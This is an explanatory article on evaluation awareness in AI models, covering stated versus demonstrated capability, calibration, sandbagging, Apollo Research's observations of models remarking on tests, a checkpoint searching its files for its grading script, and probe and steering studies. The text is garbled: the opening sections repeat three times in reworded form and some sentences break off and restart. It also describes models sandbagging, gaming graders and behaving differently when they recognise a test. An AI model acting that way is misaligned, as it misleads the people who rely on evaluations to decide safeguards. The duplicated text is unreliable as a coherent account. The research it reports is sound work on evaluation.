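# Evaluation awareness and AI models' reports of their own capabilities

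## What it means to report a capability, and to know one is being tested

Developers learn what an AI model can do by asking it and by testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its current input comes from a test rather than ordinary use, complicates both. Since 2024, researchers have seen it in frontier models, the most capable ones of their day, some of which comment on the test while taking it. This raises the question of whether a model's answers about itself and its test scores still show what it can do.

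Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could operate a tool for breaking into the controllers of a power grid. Giving the model the real tool and access to a real grid would be unsafe, so the developer can ask the model whether it could do this, or build a partial test, such as a simulated controller that covers two of the attack's ten steps, and use the result to estimate how the model would do on the other eight. If the model says it could not operate the tool and then fails the partial test, how much has the developer learned?

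### Stated and demonstrated capability

Stated capability is what a model says it can or cannot do, such as the denial in the power-grid case. Demonstrated capability is what testers measure a model doing on a test. If the same model gets twenty flawed programs in a sealed environment and breaks into seven of them, its demonstrated capability on that test is seven out of twenty. Stated and demonstrated capability can disagree, and the test score isn't automatically right, since it is also only evidence about the model's ability.

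The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model may fail a task when given one attempt and no tools, but solve it when given ten attempts and a debugger. Elicitation means improving those conditions, through prompting, tools or extra training, until the model shows its full ability. A capability report that leaves out the conditions is hard to use, because the reader can't tell whether the model or the set-up caused a failure.

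A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Testers read it for clues about why the model answered as it did, though it may not record everything that led to the answer. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional examples, to adapt it to a task or change its habits. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others, which shifts the model towards the rewarded ones. Either kind of training can bring out an ability or teach a model to hide one.

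### Three ways a report can fail

The simplest failure is that the model lacks accurate information about its own abilities. Most of the text a model learns from predates it and describes other systems, so a sincere-sounding "I can't do that" may be true of an older model and false of this one. A model can also confidently claim an ability and then do the task badly.

A developer can check for this by having the model forecast its success before it tries. Suppose a model does so on five tasks:

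| Task | Forecast chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a failing program | 90% | solved |
| Translate a contract | 80% | solved |
| Prove a lemma | 60% | failed |
| Find a flaw in a login page | 50% | solved |
| Plan a month of hospital shifts | 20% | failed |

These forecasts can be right or wrong in two ways, one of which is their overall level. Overconfidence is the amount by which the predicted success rate exceeds the actual one. Here the average forecast is 60% and the model solved three of the five tasks, also 60%, so there is no overconfidence.

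The other is discrimination, whether the model gives higher forecasts to the tasks it can do than to the ones it can't. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a small set, one can work it out by pairing each solved task with each failed one and counting the pairs in which the solved task had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half. Three solved tasks and two failed ones make six pairs. The solved task had the higher forecast in every pair except one, where the login page was solved with a forecast of 50% and the lemma failed with a forecast of 60%. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A score of 1 means that every solved task ranked above every failed one, and guessing would give 0.5.

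Either measure can change while the other stays the same. If the model had forecast 60% for every task, its overconfidence would still be zero, but its AUROC would drop to 0.5, making the forecasts useless for deciding which task to trust it with. Adding ten points to every forecast would make it overconfident by ten points without changing its AUROC. AUROC can also measure how well a reading of a model's internal state separates test prompts from ordinary ones, as in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026). AUROC does not require a cut-off above which a prompt counts as a test.

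A model may instead know its ability and misstate it. Here "know" means only that something else the model produces, such as its chain of thought or its forecasts in another setting, tracks its real ability better than the statement does. For example, training that discourages any talk of hacking could lead a model to deny skills it has, and training that rewards pleasing the user could lead it to claim skills it lacks. A developer cannot tell from the statement alone whether the model is misstating its ability or is ignorant of it. The two problems need different remedies, because improving a model's self-knowledge does not help if the model already knows its ability and reports something else.

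The remaining failure, in which the model performs differently because it recognises the test, also affects demonstrated capability. The model might take more care over something that looks like an exam than over an ordinary request, or work out what the grader checks and satisfy that instead of doing the task. Either would make its score too high. It might also underperform, which would make the score too low.

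Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test in a way that misleads the tester. Definitions differ over whether the model has to intend it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes it as "intentionally underperforming", whereas *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model concealing its true capabilities, and allows for several causes. A model might do it strategically. A developer might cause it by accident, for instance with a shallow attempt to make the model unlearn something dangerous, or with training that replaces open refusals with quiet underperformance. A malicious developer might train it in deliberately to get a model past evaluators. I think the broader definition is more useful for measuring capability, because the score understates the model's ability by the same amount whatever the cause.

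## What it means to report a capability, and to know one is being tested

Developers learn what an AI model can do by asking it and by testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its current input is part of a test rather than ordinary use, complicates both. Since 2024, researchers have observed it in frontier models, the most capable of their day, and some of these models comment on the test while taking it. This raises the question of whether a model's answers about itself and its test scores still show what it can do.

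A developer may want to know whether a new model could operate a tool for breaking into power grid controllers, but nobody can safely give the model the real tool and a real grid. The developer can instead ask the model whether it could do this, or build a partial test, such as a simulated controller that covers two of the attack's ten steps, and use the result to estimate how the model would do on the other eight. If the model says it could not operate the tool and then also fails the partial test, how much has the developer learned?

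### Stated and demonstrated capability

Stated capability is what a model says it can or cannot do, such as the denial in the power-grid case. Demonstrated capability is what testers measure a model doing on a test. If the same model gets twenty flawed programs in a sealed environment and breaks into seven, its demonstrated capability on that test is seven out of twenty. The two can differ, and the test result isn't automatically right, since a score is also only evidence about an ability.

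The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model may fail a task in one attempt with no tools but solve it in ten attempts with a debugger. Elicitation is the work of improving those conditions, through prompting, tools or extra training, until the model shows its full ability. If a capability report leaves out the conditions, the reader can't tell whether a failure was caused by the model or the set-up.

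A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Testers read it for clues about why the model answered as it did, though it may not record everything that led to the answer. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on additional examples to adapt it to a task or change its behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewards some of a model's outputs and penalises others, which shifts the model towards the rewarded ones. Developers can use either kind of training to bring out an ability, but either can also teach a model to hide one.

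### Three ways a report can fail

The simplest reason a model misreports a capability is that it does not know what it can do. The text about AI that it learns from mostly predates it and describes other systems, so it may say "I can't do that" about a task that only older models could not do. A model can just as easily overestimate itself and promise work that it then botches.

A developer can check for this by having the model forecast its success before it tries. Suppose a model does so on five tasks:

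| Task | Forecast chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a failing program | 90% | solved |
| Translate a contract | 80% | solved |
| Prove a lemma | 60% | failed |
| Find a flaw in a login page | 50% | solved |
| Plan a month of hospital shifts | 20% | failed |

One way to assess these forecasts is by their overall level. Overconfidence is the amount by which the predicted success rate exceeds the actual one. Here the average forecast is 60% and the model solved three of the five tasks, also 60%, so there is no overconfidence.

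The other is discrimination, whether the model gives higher forecasts to the tasks it can do than to the ones it can't. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which one can calculate for a small set by pairing each solved task with each failed one. Three solved tasks and two failed ones make six pairs. The solved task had the higher forecast in five of them; the exception pairs the solved login page, at 50%, with the failed lemma, at 60%. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair. A score of 1 means every solved task ranked above every failed one, and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

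Overconfidence and AUROC can each change without the other. If the model had forecast 60% for every task, its overconfidence would still be zero, but its AUROC would drop to 0.5, making the forecasts useless for deciding which task to trust it with. If it had added ten points to every forecast, it would be overconfident by ten points, but its AUROC would be unchanged. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, also use AUROC to measure how well a reading of a model's internal state separates test prompts from ordinary ones. This way, they don't have to choose a cut-off above which a prompt counts as a test.

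A model may also know its ability and misstate it. It "knows" its ability only in the sense that something else it produces, such as its chain of thought or its forecasts in another setting, tracks that ability better than the statement does. Training that discourages any talk of hacking could lead a model to deny skills it has, and training that rewards pleasing the user could lead it to claim skills it lacks. A developer cannot tell from the statement alone whether the model misstated its ability or did not know it, and the two problems have different remedies.

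Demonstrated capability is also misleading when a model performs differently because it recognises the test. The model might score too high because it takes more care over something that looks like an exam than over an ordinary request, or because it works out what the grader checks and satisfies that instead of doing the task. It could also underperform and score too low.

Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test in a way that misleads the tester. Definitions differ over whether the model has to intend it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes it as "intentionally underperforming". *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model concealing its true capabilities, and allows for several causes. A model might do it strategically. A developer might cause it by accident, for instance through a shallow attempt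 to make the model unlearn something dangerous, or through training that replaces open refusals with quiet underperformance. A malicious developer might train a model to sandbag to get it past the evaluators. The broader definition is more practical for judging capability, because the score is wrong by the same amount whatever the cause.

Scores can also be wrong when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, the score is inflated, a problem Bengio and colleagues list as data contamination. Weak elicitation makes the score too low. A test may also differ too much from the real job. The LessWrong post *a framework for eval awareness* describes a model that designs a company's security alone in a realistic test, believes the work is real, and then does badly in deployment because the actual job is on a team. So a gap between performance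 in testing and in deployment doesn't by itself show that the model recognized the test.

### Recognising a test

Verbalised awareness is evaluation awareness that the model states in its reasoning or its answer, with a sentence like "This appears to be a test." Testers can count such sentences, usually by having another model flag them in the transcripts. Silent awareness, which the model does not state, is much harder to establish.

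*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to tell whether a model has recognised a test. Counting how often a model says it is being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test. If the count falls from one model to its successor, the new model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise just as many and mention them less often. Asking the model whether it thinks it is in a test changes the input, and the answer doesn't reveal whether the model had recognised the test while it was working on the original prompt. The tester can't rely on the prompt's source either, because a model may treat a benchmark item as an ordinary request, and ordinary users sometimes type things that look exactly like a test.

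That leaves the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers fit linear probes to them, which are simple formulas that turn the activations into a single score for how test-like the input is. Checking a probe requires cases where someone already knows whether the model recognised the test, and researchers lack those cases. The probe could be responding only to exam-style formatting. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) caution in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* that a lower score on their own probe means less awareness only if the probe captures awareness and the model represents awareness in the linear form that the probe assumes.

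Donnelly and colleagues try to supply the missing cases with a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a fault so that researchers can try out methods for finding it. Their model learned to put a particular symbol in its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The symbol serves as the label, at least for that model.

None of this requires a view on machine consciousness. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) claim that signs of a test have become one of the inputs that shape models' behaviour. They explicitly decline to claim that models are "aware" in any philosophically loaded sense.

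Recognising a test can distort a model's score only if the model also infers what the test measures and acts on that inference. Suppose a prompt presents a deliberately broken web server and instructs the model to submit a secret string found on it. The model may well recognise this as a test without knowing whether it measures hacking skill or willingness to refuse. *A framework for eval awareness* distinguishes confidence about being in a test from knowledge of the test's purpose. A model that thinks the test measures refusal may decline the task and score zero on hacking without intending to hide its skill. One that thinks it measures hacking skill may try its best, hold back, or do what it would have done anyway.

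Metagaming is a model's reasoning about how its output will be graded or overseen, beyond what the task requires. It occurs most often around the middle step, and it does not establish whether the model will act.

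## What it means to report a capability, and to know one is being tested

Developers learn what an AI model can do by asking it and by testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its current input is part of a test rather than ordinary use, complicates both methods. Researchers have observed it since 2024 in frontier models, the most capable at the time, and some of these models comment on the test while taking it. This raises the question of whether a model's test scores and its answers about itself still show what it can do.

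A developer may want to know whether a new model could operate a tool for breaking into the controllers of a power grid. Testing the model with the real tool on a real grid would be unsafe. The developer can instead ask the model whether it could do it, or build a partial test, such as a simulated controller that covers two of the attack's ten steps, and use the result to infer how the model would do on the other eight. If the model says it could not operate the tool and then also fails the partial test, how much has the developer learned?

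### Stated and demonstrated capability

Stated capability is what a model says it can or cannot do, such as the denial in the power-grid case. Demonstrated capability is what testers measure a model doing on a test. If testers give the same model twenty flawed programs in a sealed environment and it breaks into seven, its demonstrated capability on that test is seven out of twenty. Stated and demonstrated capability can differ, and the test result isn't automatically more accurate, since a score is also only evidence about an ability.

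*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model may fail a task in one attempt with no tools but solve it in ten attempts with a debugger. Elicitation means improving those conditions, through prompting, tools or extra training, until the model shows its full ability. If a capability report leaves out the conditions, readers can't tell whether a failure was due to the model or the set-up.

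A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Testers read it for clues about why the model answered as it did, but it may not record everything that led to the answer. Fine-tuning is training an existing model on more examples to adapt it to a task or change its behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewards some of a model's outputs and penalises others, which shifts the model towards the rewarded ones. Either kind of training can bring out an ability or teach a model to hide one.

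### Three ways a report can fail

The simplest failure is that the model lacks accurate information about its own abilities. Most of the text a model learns from predates it and describes other systems, so it may say "I can't do that" about a task that only older models couldn't do. It can just as well promise work that it then does badly.

A developer can check for this by having the model forecast its success before it tries. Suppose a model does so on five tasks:

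| Task | Forecast chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a failing program | 90% | solved |
| Translate a contract | 80% | solved |
| Prove a lemma | 60% | failed |
| Find a flaw in a login page | 50% | solved |
| Plan a month of hospital shifts | 20% | failed |

These forecasts can be right or wrong in two ways, one of which is their overall level. Overconfidence is the amount by which the predicted success rate exceeds the actual success rate. Here the average forecast is 60% and the model solved three of the five tasks, also 60%, so there is no overconfidence.

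The other is discrimination, whether the model gives higher forecasts to the tasks it can do than to the ones it can't. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a small set, one can calculate it by pairing each solved task with each failed one and finding the share of pairs in which the solved task had the higher forecast, counting a tie as half a pair. Here, three solved tasks and two failed ones make six pairs. The solved task had the higher forecast in five of them; the exception is the pair with the solved login page, at 50%, and the failed lemma, at 60%. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A score of 1 means that every solved task ranked above every failed one, and guessing would give 0.5.

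Either measure can change while the other stays the same. If the model had forecast 60% for every task, its overconfidence would still be zero, but its AUROC would drop to 0.5, and the forecasts would be useless for deciding which task to trust it with. If it had added ten points to every forecast, it would be overconfident by ten points, but its AUROC would be unchanged. AUROC needs no cut-off and can also measure other kinds of separation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses it to measure how well a reading of a model's internal state separates test prompts from ordinary ones.

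A model may also know its ability and misstate it. Here, "know" means only that something else the model produces, such as its chain of thought or its forecasts in another setting, reflects its real ability more accurately than the statement does. A model might deny skills it has because training discouraged any talk of hacking, or claim skills it lacks because training rewarded pleasing the user. Misstatement and ignorance need different remedies, but a developer cannot tell which is present from the statement alone.

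A model can perform differently because it recognises the test, which makes demonstrated capability unreliable too. It might take more care over something that looks like an exam than over an ordinary request, or work out what the grader checks and satisfy that instead of doing the task. Its score would then be too high. It might also underperform, which would make the score too low.

Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test in a way that misleads the tester. Definitions differ over whether the model has to intend it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines it as "intentionally underperforming". *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model concealing its true capabilities, and allows for several causes. A model might do it strategically. A developer might cause it by accident, for instance with a shallow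 attempt to make the model unlearn something dangerous, or with training that stops the model from openly refusing but leaves it quietly underperforming. A malicious developer might train it in to get a model past the evaluators. The broader definition is more practical for judging capability, because the score is misleading whatever the cause.

Test scores can also be misleading when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Training on a benchmark's questions inflates a model's score, a problem that Bengio and colleagues list as data contamination. Weak elicitation makes the score too low. A test may also differ too much from the real job. The LessWrong post *a framework for eval awareness* describes a model that designs a company's security in a realistic test and believes the work is real, but behaves quite differently in deployment because the actual job is on a team. So a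 gap between a model's behavior in testing and in deployment doesn't by itself show that it recognized the test.

### Recognising a test

Verbalised awareness is evaluation awareness that the model states in its reasoning or its answer, with a sentence like "This appears to be a test." Testers can count these statements, usually by having another model read the transcripts and flag them. Silent awareness is evaluation awareness that the model does not state, and it is much harder to establish.

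*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to tell whether a model has recognised a test. Counting how often a model says it is being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test. If the count falls from one model to its successor, the new model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise just as many and mention them less often. Asking the model whether it thinks it is in a test changes the input, and the answer doesn't reveal whether the model had recognised the test while working on the original prompt. The tester also can't infer recognition from a prompt's source, because a model may treat a benchmark item as an ordinary request, and ordinary users sometimes type things that look exactly like a test.

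Researchers also look for evaluation awareness in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They fit linear probes, simple formulas that turn the activations into a single score for how test-like the input is. Checking a probe requires cases where someone already knows whether the model recognised the test, and researchers lack such cases. The probe might be detecting only exam-style formatting. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) similarly caution in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* that a lower score on their own probe means less awareness only if the probe captures awareness and the model represents awareness in the linear form the probe assumes.

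Donnelly and colleagues try to supply the missing cases with a model organism, a model trained to show a fault so that researchers can try out methods for finding it. They trained theirs to put a particular symbol in its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The symbol then serves as the label, at least for that model.

None of this requires a view on machine consciousness. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) claim that signs of a test have become one of the inputs that shape models' behaviour. They explicitly decline to claim that models are "aware" in any philosophically loaded sense.

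To game a score, a model has to take three separate steps. It must recognise the test, infer what the test measures, and act on that inference. For example, a prompt might contain a deliberately broken web server and an instruction to submit a secret string hidden on it. A model may well recognise this as a test without knowing whether it measures hacking skill or willingness to refuse. *A framework for eval awareness* distinguishes confidence about being in a test from knowing what the test is for. A model that guesses "refusal" may decline the task and score zero on hacking without meaning to hide its skill. One that guesses "hacking skill" may try its best, hold back, or do what it would have done anyway. Reasoning about how an output will be graded or overseen, beyond what the task itself requires, is called metagaming.

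Feng and colleagues distinguish saying that something is a test from recognising it as one and from acting on that recognition. A model can remark on a test and still do the task as it otherwise would, or it can adjust its answer without writing why. Neither a remark nor its absence therefore shows whether a score is accurate. The adjustment may also be unplanned. People tend to behave differently under observation without deciding to (the Hawthorne effect), and the LessWrong post separates drift of that kind from "evaluation gaming", its term for a strategic response to a test's scoring or consequences.

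### Why a score that is too low matters

Capability results feed into decisions about release. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, points out that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie deployment, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds, and that developers rely on evaluations to judge where a model stands. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and for a model that reaches Critical it requires safeguards during development as well. (In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).)

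A score that is too high can lead a developer to restrict a harmless model, or a customer to rely on a skill the model lacks. If the score is too low, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold and get fewer safeguards than it needs. Taylor and colleagues warn that neither users nor outside parties then understand the risk.

Test recognition weakens the conclusion that a model stays below a capability threshold much more than the conclusion that it can do a task. If the model succeeded by doing the task, it can do it at least under those conditions, but a low score may understate how well it performs in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues express the effect as a difference, ED = P_T − P_D, where P_T is the result under test-like conditions and P_D is the result under conditions like ordinary use. Suppose a developer adds safeguards at a success rate of 20%, and the model scores 10%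 on the test. If signs of a test lower its performance by 25 percentage points, then ED is −25 and its success rate in ordinary use is 10 − (−25) = 35%, well above the threshold.

Running the test more often doesn't help. Suppose half the prompts look like tests and half look like ordinary use, and the developer records only the average. A model that fails every test-like prompt and solves every ordinary one averages 50%, the same as a model that solves half of each. To tell these models apart, the developer has to score the two kinds of prompt separately. That requires a convincing imitation of ordinary use, and for some tasks nobody can build one.

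Several companies faced a similar problem to the power-grid developer's in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies' pre-release tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and that the companies released the models with additional safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI also acted without proof. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites "preliminary evidence" that the company's upcoming model Astra may meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as one reason its work on safeguards is urgent. In both cases the evidence suggested danger or could not exclude it. The power-grid developer instead has two pieces of evidence that suggest safety, the model's denial and its failure on a partial test, and must decide whether they justify leaving out a safeguard.

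## Models that remark on the test they are taking, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus took an information retrieval test. The tester hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a long set of documents on other topics, then asked the model about it. The model wrote that someone might have inserted the sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention", since it did not fit the other topics. A year later Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers or users), quoted the remark as an early sign of evaluation awareness.

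Apollo gives the model's remark as a single example, without a rate. Making the remark takes no special knowledge of AI testing, because the hidden sentence stood out from the text around it and the model named two reasons why someone might have put it there. The remark also doesn't cast doubt on a good score, because a model that finds the hidden sentence has shown the ability being tested, whatever it wrote about the person who hid it.

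For its own observations, from March 2025, Apollo set up Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an agent that acted through a command line and gave it tasks that required looking through files. Some of the files described the model's own situation, such as whether anyone was monitoring it. In one group of tests, Apollo told the model that the test measured its ability in a subject such as biology or cybersecurity, and gave it ten multiple-choice questions. While working, the model came across a document in which its developers said they hoped it would do badly and warned that too high a score would trigger an unlearning process.

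In one transcript the model reasoned that the task looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and that the real test might be "whether I follow instructions accurately regardless of the stated consequences". This was close to the truth, because Apollo cared more about whether the model would give its ten answers honestly than about the answers themselves.

To count such remarks, Apollo had a grader model quote any passage in the transcripts that showed awareness of a test and then give a verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated most often in one version of this sandbagging test, 33% of the time. Because the scenario already announces an exam, the original grader instructions produced many false positives, so Apollo used separate instructions for this test. From quick manual checks, Apollo estimated a false-positive rate below 1% for a different group of tests, but it gives no such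 figure for the sandbagging transcripts.

Apollo gave the model chances to disable its monitoring or copy itself to another server. The model often remarked that the situation was artificial, and took a planted memo about the developer's goals as a test of whether it would stick to the goal in its instructions. Apollo found no transcript in which the model named the behaviour Apollo was actually testing for.

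Apollo also ran the grader on models that write no reasoning before they act, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched off. These models mentioned a test at most 1% of the time, but Apollo points out that this doesn't show they were unaware of being tested.

The results differed when Apollo showed models a finished transcript and asked them to guess why the interaction took place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always identified the monitoring and self-copying scenarios as tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The answers depended partly on the transcript's file format. GPT-4.5 was less likely to call a transcript an alignment test in JSON than in XML, while the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the opposite. Apollo treats the results as a noisy measure.

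Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in autumn 2025, showed even more signs of evaluation awareness, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk on Apollo's work. Anthropic measured how often the model's outputs referred to being tested, then suppressed some of the internal features that had grown stronger during its alignment training. Suppressing a feature associated with fake or suspicious content made these references much rarer. Other features in the experiment concerned fictional content and machine-generated text, so a model may be responding to made-up content in general, including short stories, rather than to tests specifically.

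### Rising counts

Stated awareness can also rise within a single training run. Hobbhahn reports that it rose from 2% at an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to 20.6% at a late one in an experimental reinforcement-learning run that Apollo studied with OpenAI. FAR.AI, which published the talk, summarises this as a jump from the 1 or 2% that Hobbhahn remembers for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in the talk both the 2% and the 20.6% come from the OpenAI run.

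The late checkpoint's chain of thought included speculation about what the scoring might reward and whether there was a second evaluation "under the hood" of the announced one. The model also regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it. Hobbhahn thinks this probably came from reinforcement learning. That seems plausible, since rewarding outputs that satisfy a grader could also favour reasoning about graders. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, he instead pointed to the fine-tuning meant to align the model, but asked his audience to correct him if he was wrong.

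When Apollo and OpenAI trained a model against scheming, they filtered out, at an early stage, the training examples that contained evaluation awareness, but the model still stated such awareness more often after a short training run. Anthropic also saw stated awareness increase while it trained Claude Opus 4.5, which ended at about the same level as Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite a different training procedure. Hobbhahn concludes that everyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning should expect the same increase.

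That prediction rests on only two developers, but later findings fit it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that the Singapore lab Neo Research tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, and that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as quoted by the blog thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. That increase doesn't establish the blog's further assumption that future Astra models will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course.

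Newer models don't always state awareness of being tested more often. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found stated awareness of alignment tests in 43% of samples from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint but in only 16% from the later GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, Forkast gives 41.1% at high reasoning effort. If Apollo used comparable tests and settings, the rate fell by more than half and then nearly recovered across the three models. It seems unlikely that the models' ability to recognise a test changed in the same way.

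### Remarks on things that are not tests

A model can suspect a test because it has false beliefs about the world. Apollo built a scenario that depended on OpenAI's o4-mini believing something about its successor. The model did not accept that o4 or o5 existed and insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5. Apollo had to rewrite the whole scenario around the model's false beliefs before the model found it plausible. With those beliefs, the model might find some real requests implausible too. Hobbhahn says that models are also sometimes confused about the date, so a more realistic scenario can make them more suspicious.

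Before training their model organism, Donnelly and colleagues had a judge model check the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, the model they started from, for remarks about being tested. The prompts included WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The judge found remarks that the prompt's purpose was evaluation in 9.5% of WildChat cases and in no MMLU cases, although it found remarks that the prompt was a test question in 34.5% of MMLU cases.

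Some WildChat users may have been testing the chatbot, since the collection includes attempts to bypass its safeguards. But a tester who counted only statements about an evaluation's purpose would conclude that Qwen recognised tests more often in real conversations than in an exam. Researchers usually treat counts of remarks as a lower bound on awareness, but this holds only if the remarks are correct and the judge model classifies them correctly.

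### Comparing remarks with activations

A model may be aware of a test without saying so, and one way to check is to look inside the model. In August 2026 Heidari and colleagues did this for six open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Two were from the Qwen3 family, two from Olmo3, and one each from Gemma4 and Nemotron, and they had between 7 and 49 billion parameters.

Their linear probe starts from sixteen pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair presents the situation as ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other as a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). A model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer the researchers recorded the activations at the prompt's last token, a token being a word or piece of a word. They subtracted the evaluator version from the real-user version and averaged the sixteen differences. The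 result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v in the space of activations. For any new prompt with activations a, the probe's score is

s = a · v

which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. A high score means that the activations resemble those for a real user, and a low score that they resemble those for an evaluator.

The researchers then tried the probe on 100 WildChat prompts and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated this with ten different samples. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results makes the probe look somewhat better than it is, though Heidari and colleagues report that a random direction did not separate the prompts in the same way. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the probe tended to rank the benchmark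 prompts as more ordinary than the WildChat prompts.

The same models' outputs rarely mentioned a test. Each model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored them 0 (no awareness), 1 (weak or ambiguous), 2 (explicit) or 3 (adapting strategically to the test). The share of outputs scoring above 0 ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron to 6.1% for Olmo3-32B, and nearly all of these scored 1. To keep the counts cautious, the researchers had told the judge to pick the lower category when unsure.

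They then compared the probe and the judge prompt by prompt. If both measure awareness, the prompts the probe scored as most test-like should also have drawn the most remarks, but they mostly didn't. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, stayed below 0.19 in absolute value for every model and layer. Mutual information, which can also detect relationships that aren't a steady rise or fall, was close to zero. Reading the probe at the end of the answer rather than before the answer made no difference.

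The figure of 0.19 needs careful interpretation, because a correlation can't get very high when almost every output has the same score. Even if a probe ranked every output with a remark above every output without one, the correlation would be only about √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the share of outputs with a remark. That comes to 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where p is 0.061, and 0.07 for Nemotron, which had about five such outputs in 3,000.

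Random directions are a fairer comparison because they are subject to the same limit. The probe's best correlation was lower than the best from a random direction in four of the six models, and only slightly higher in Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124). So the probe did little or no better than chance at predicting which prompts would draw a remark.

This could still happen with a probe that works. All 1,000 prompts came from the same benchmark, and if a model recognised each one as a test, the probe would have no differences in awareness to find. Whether the model then mentioned being tested might depend on something else, such as how long it reasoned. The experiment shows that the probe and the count can't be used in place of each other, but not that the other 94% of outputs conceal awareness.

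Heidari and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the activations of four of the models as they wrote, a technique called steering. Steering towards the evaluator side raised the judge's average score by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on the three-point scale. The direction therefore has some influence on what a model writes about tests, even though it doesn't predict which prompts draw a remark. This is limited evidence of awareness, because the direction comes from prompts that mention an AI evaluator, and adding it may simply prime the model to write about evaluators, much as mentioning them in the prompt would. Strong steering also damaged the output, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned nothing.

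The Olmo3 models allow one more comparison, because their developer publishes copies from several stages of training. The base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to answer like an assistant, preference training teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones, and the last version is trained to reason at length. The share of outputs with any sign of awareness changed as follows:

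| Training stage | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.73% | 3.37% |
| Preference training | 2.50% | 3.83% |
| Reasoning model | 3.23% | 6.10% |

The probe could already separate the two kinds of prompt in the base models, and it improved after supervised fine-tuning. Its direction then hardly changed (the cosine similarity between the later versions was at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction). Yet the larger model's rate of remarks about tests rose from 3.4% to 6.1%. Training may have changed how often that model mentions tests more than how well it distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

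### Recognising a test or recognising its format

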